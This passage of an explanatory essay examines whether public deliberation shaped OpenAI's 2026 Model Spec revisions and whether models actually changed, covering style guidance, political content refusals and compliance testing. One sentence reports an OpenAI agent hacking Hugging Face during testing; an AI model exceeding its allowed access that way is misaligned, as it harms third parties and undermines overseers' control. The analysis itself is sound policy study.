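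A larger rewrite followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in practice to the old one, with the same red lines and essentially the same order of authority. He notes that few people would disagree with the five values and that they often conflict. The same was true of much of CCAI's Public constitution.

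Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that the model should adapt to each user's language, culture and preferences. This reduces the role that a public vote could play. CCAI's participants had voted for "clear and concise answers", but under OpenAI's new approach the model should treat that more as a preference to learn from each person's comments than as a rule for everyone.

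This seems sensible for style, where one user's choice hardly affects anyone else. But it doesn't help with political targeting, where the person asking and the person receiving the message want different things. OpenAI also kept some firmer rules. For example, users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't adopt one just because they would probably like to hear it.

Another addition allows the model, when helping someone compare job offers, to use priorities the person has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, provided it makes these assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. Participants in Meta's 2023 forum had favoured much the same arrangement for chatbots that use past conversations. But Meta organised that forum to inform its own decisions, and OpenAI could have reached the same rule through user complaints, privacy law or common sense.

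Events may have influenced the new Spec more than any survey did. OpenAI added guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, and CNA linked the update to growing scrutiny after one of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Participants in the 2025 survey had judged chatbot responses, not agents acting on their own.

OpenAI invited the public to comment on the new values and the trade-offs between them. An open invitation can bring in useful criticism from people who have read the document closely, but it can't show how common their views are.

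### Did the models change?

Even when a public proposal reaches the Spec, a model may not follow it. OpenAI has said with each of these versions that its models don't yet fully reflect the text. In its March 2026 account, it gives several reasons. Training may lag behind an update, or teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec. No training can cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

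OpenAI usually tries to keep the Spec no more than about three months ahead of its models. On that schedule, the clearer October 2025 wording on political content should have reached released models by around January 2026. It may or may not have made them more willing to write a speech about a named politician.

OpenAI measures how well its models follow the Spec. Along with the March account, it released test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's claims as possible, and reported that newer models complied better than older ones. It believes that most of this improvement is genuine and that a small part comes from judging older models by newer rules. But newer models also differ in size, data and training methods, and most of the rules tested have no known connection with the survey, so the higher scores can't show that public input caused any of the improvement.

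The one change that does have such a connection would be fairly easy to test. The old and new versions of the political passage are both public and differ by only a couple of sentences. Researchers could give each version to the same model, along with a few hundred requests for speeches and articles about real politicians, and count the refusals. This would at least show whether the new wording can change a model's answers. To find out whether it changed a released model, OpenAI would have to train two otherwise identical copies, one on each version, as Huang and colleagues did with the two constitutions.
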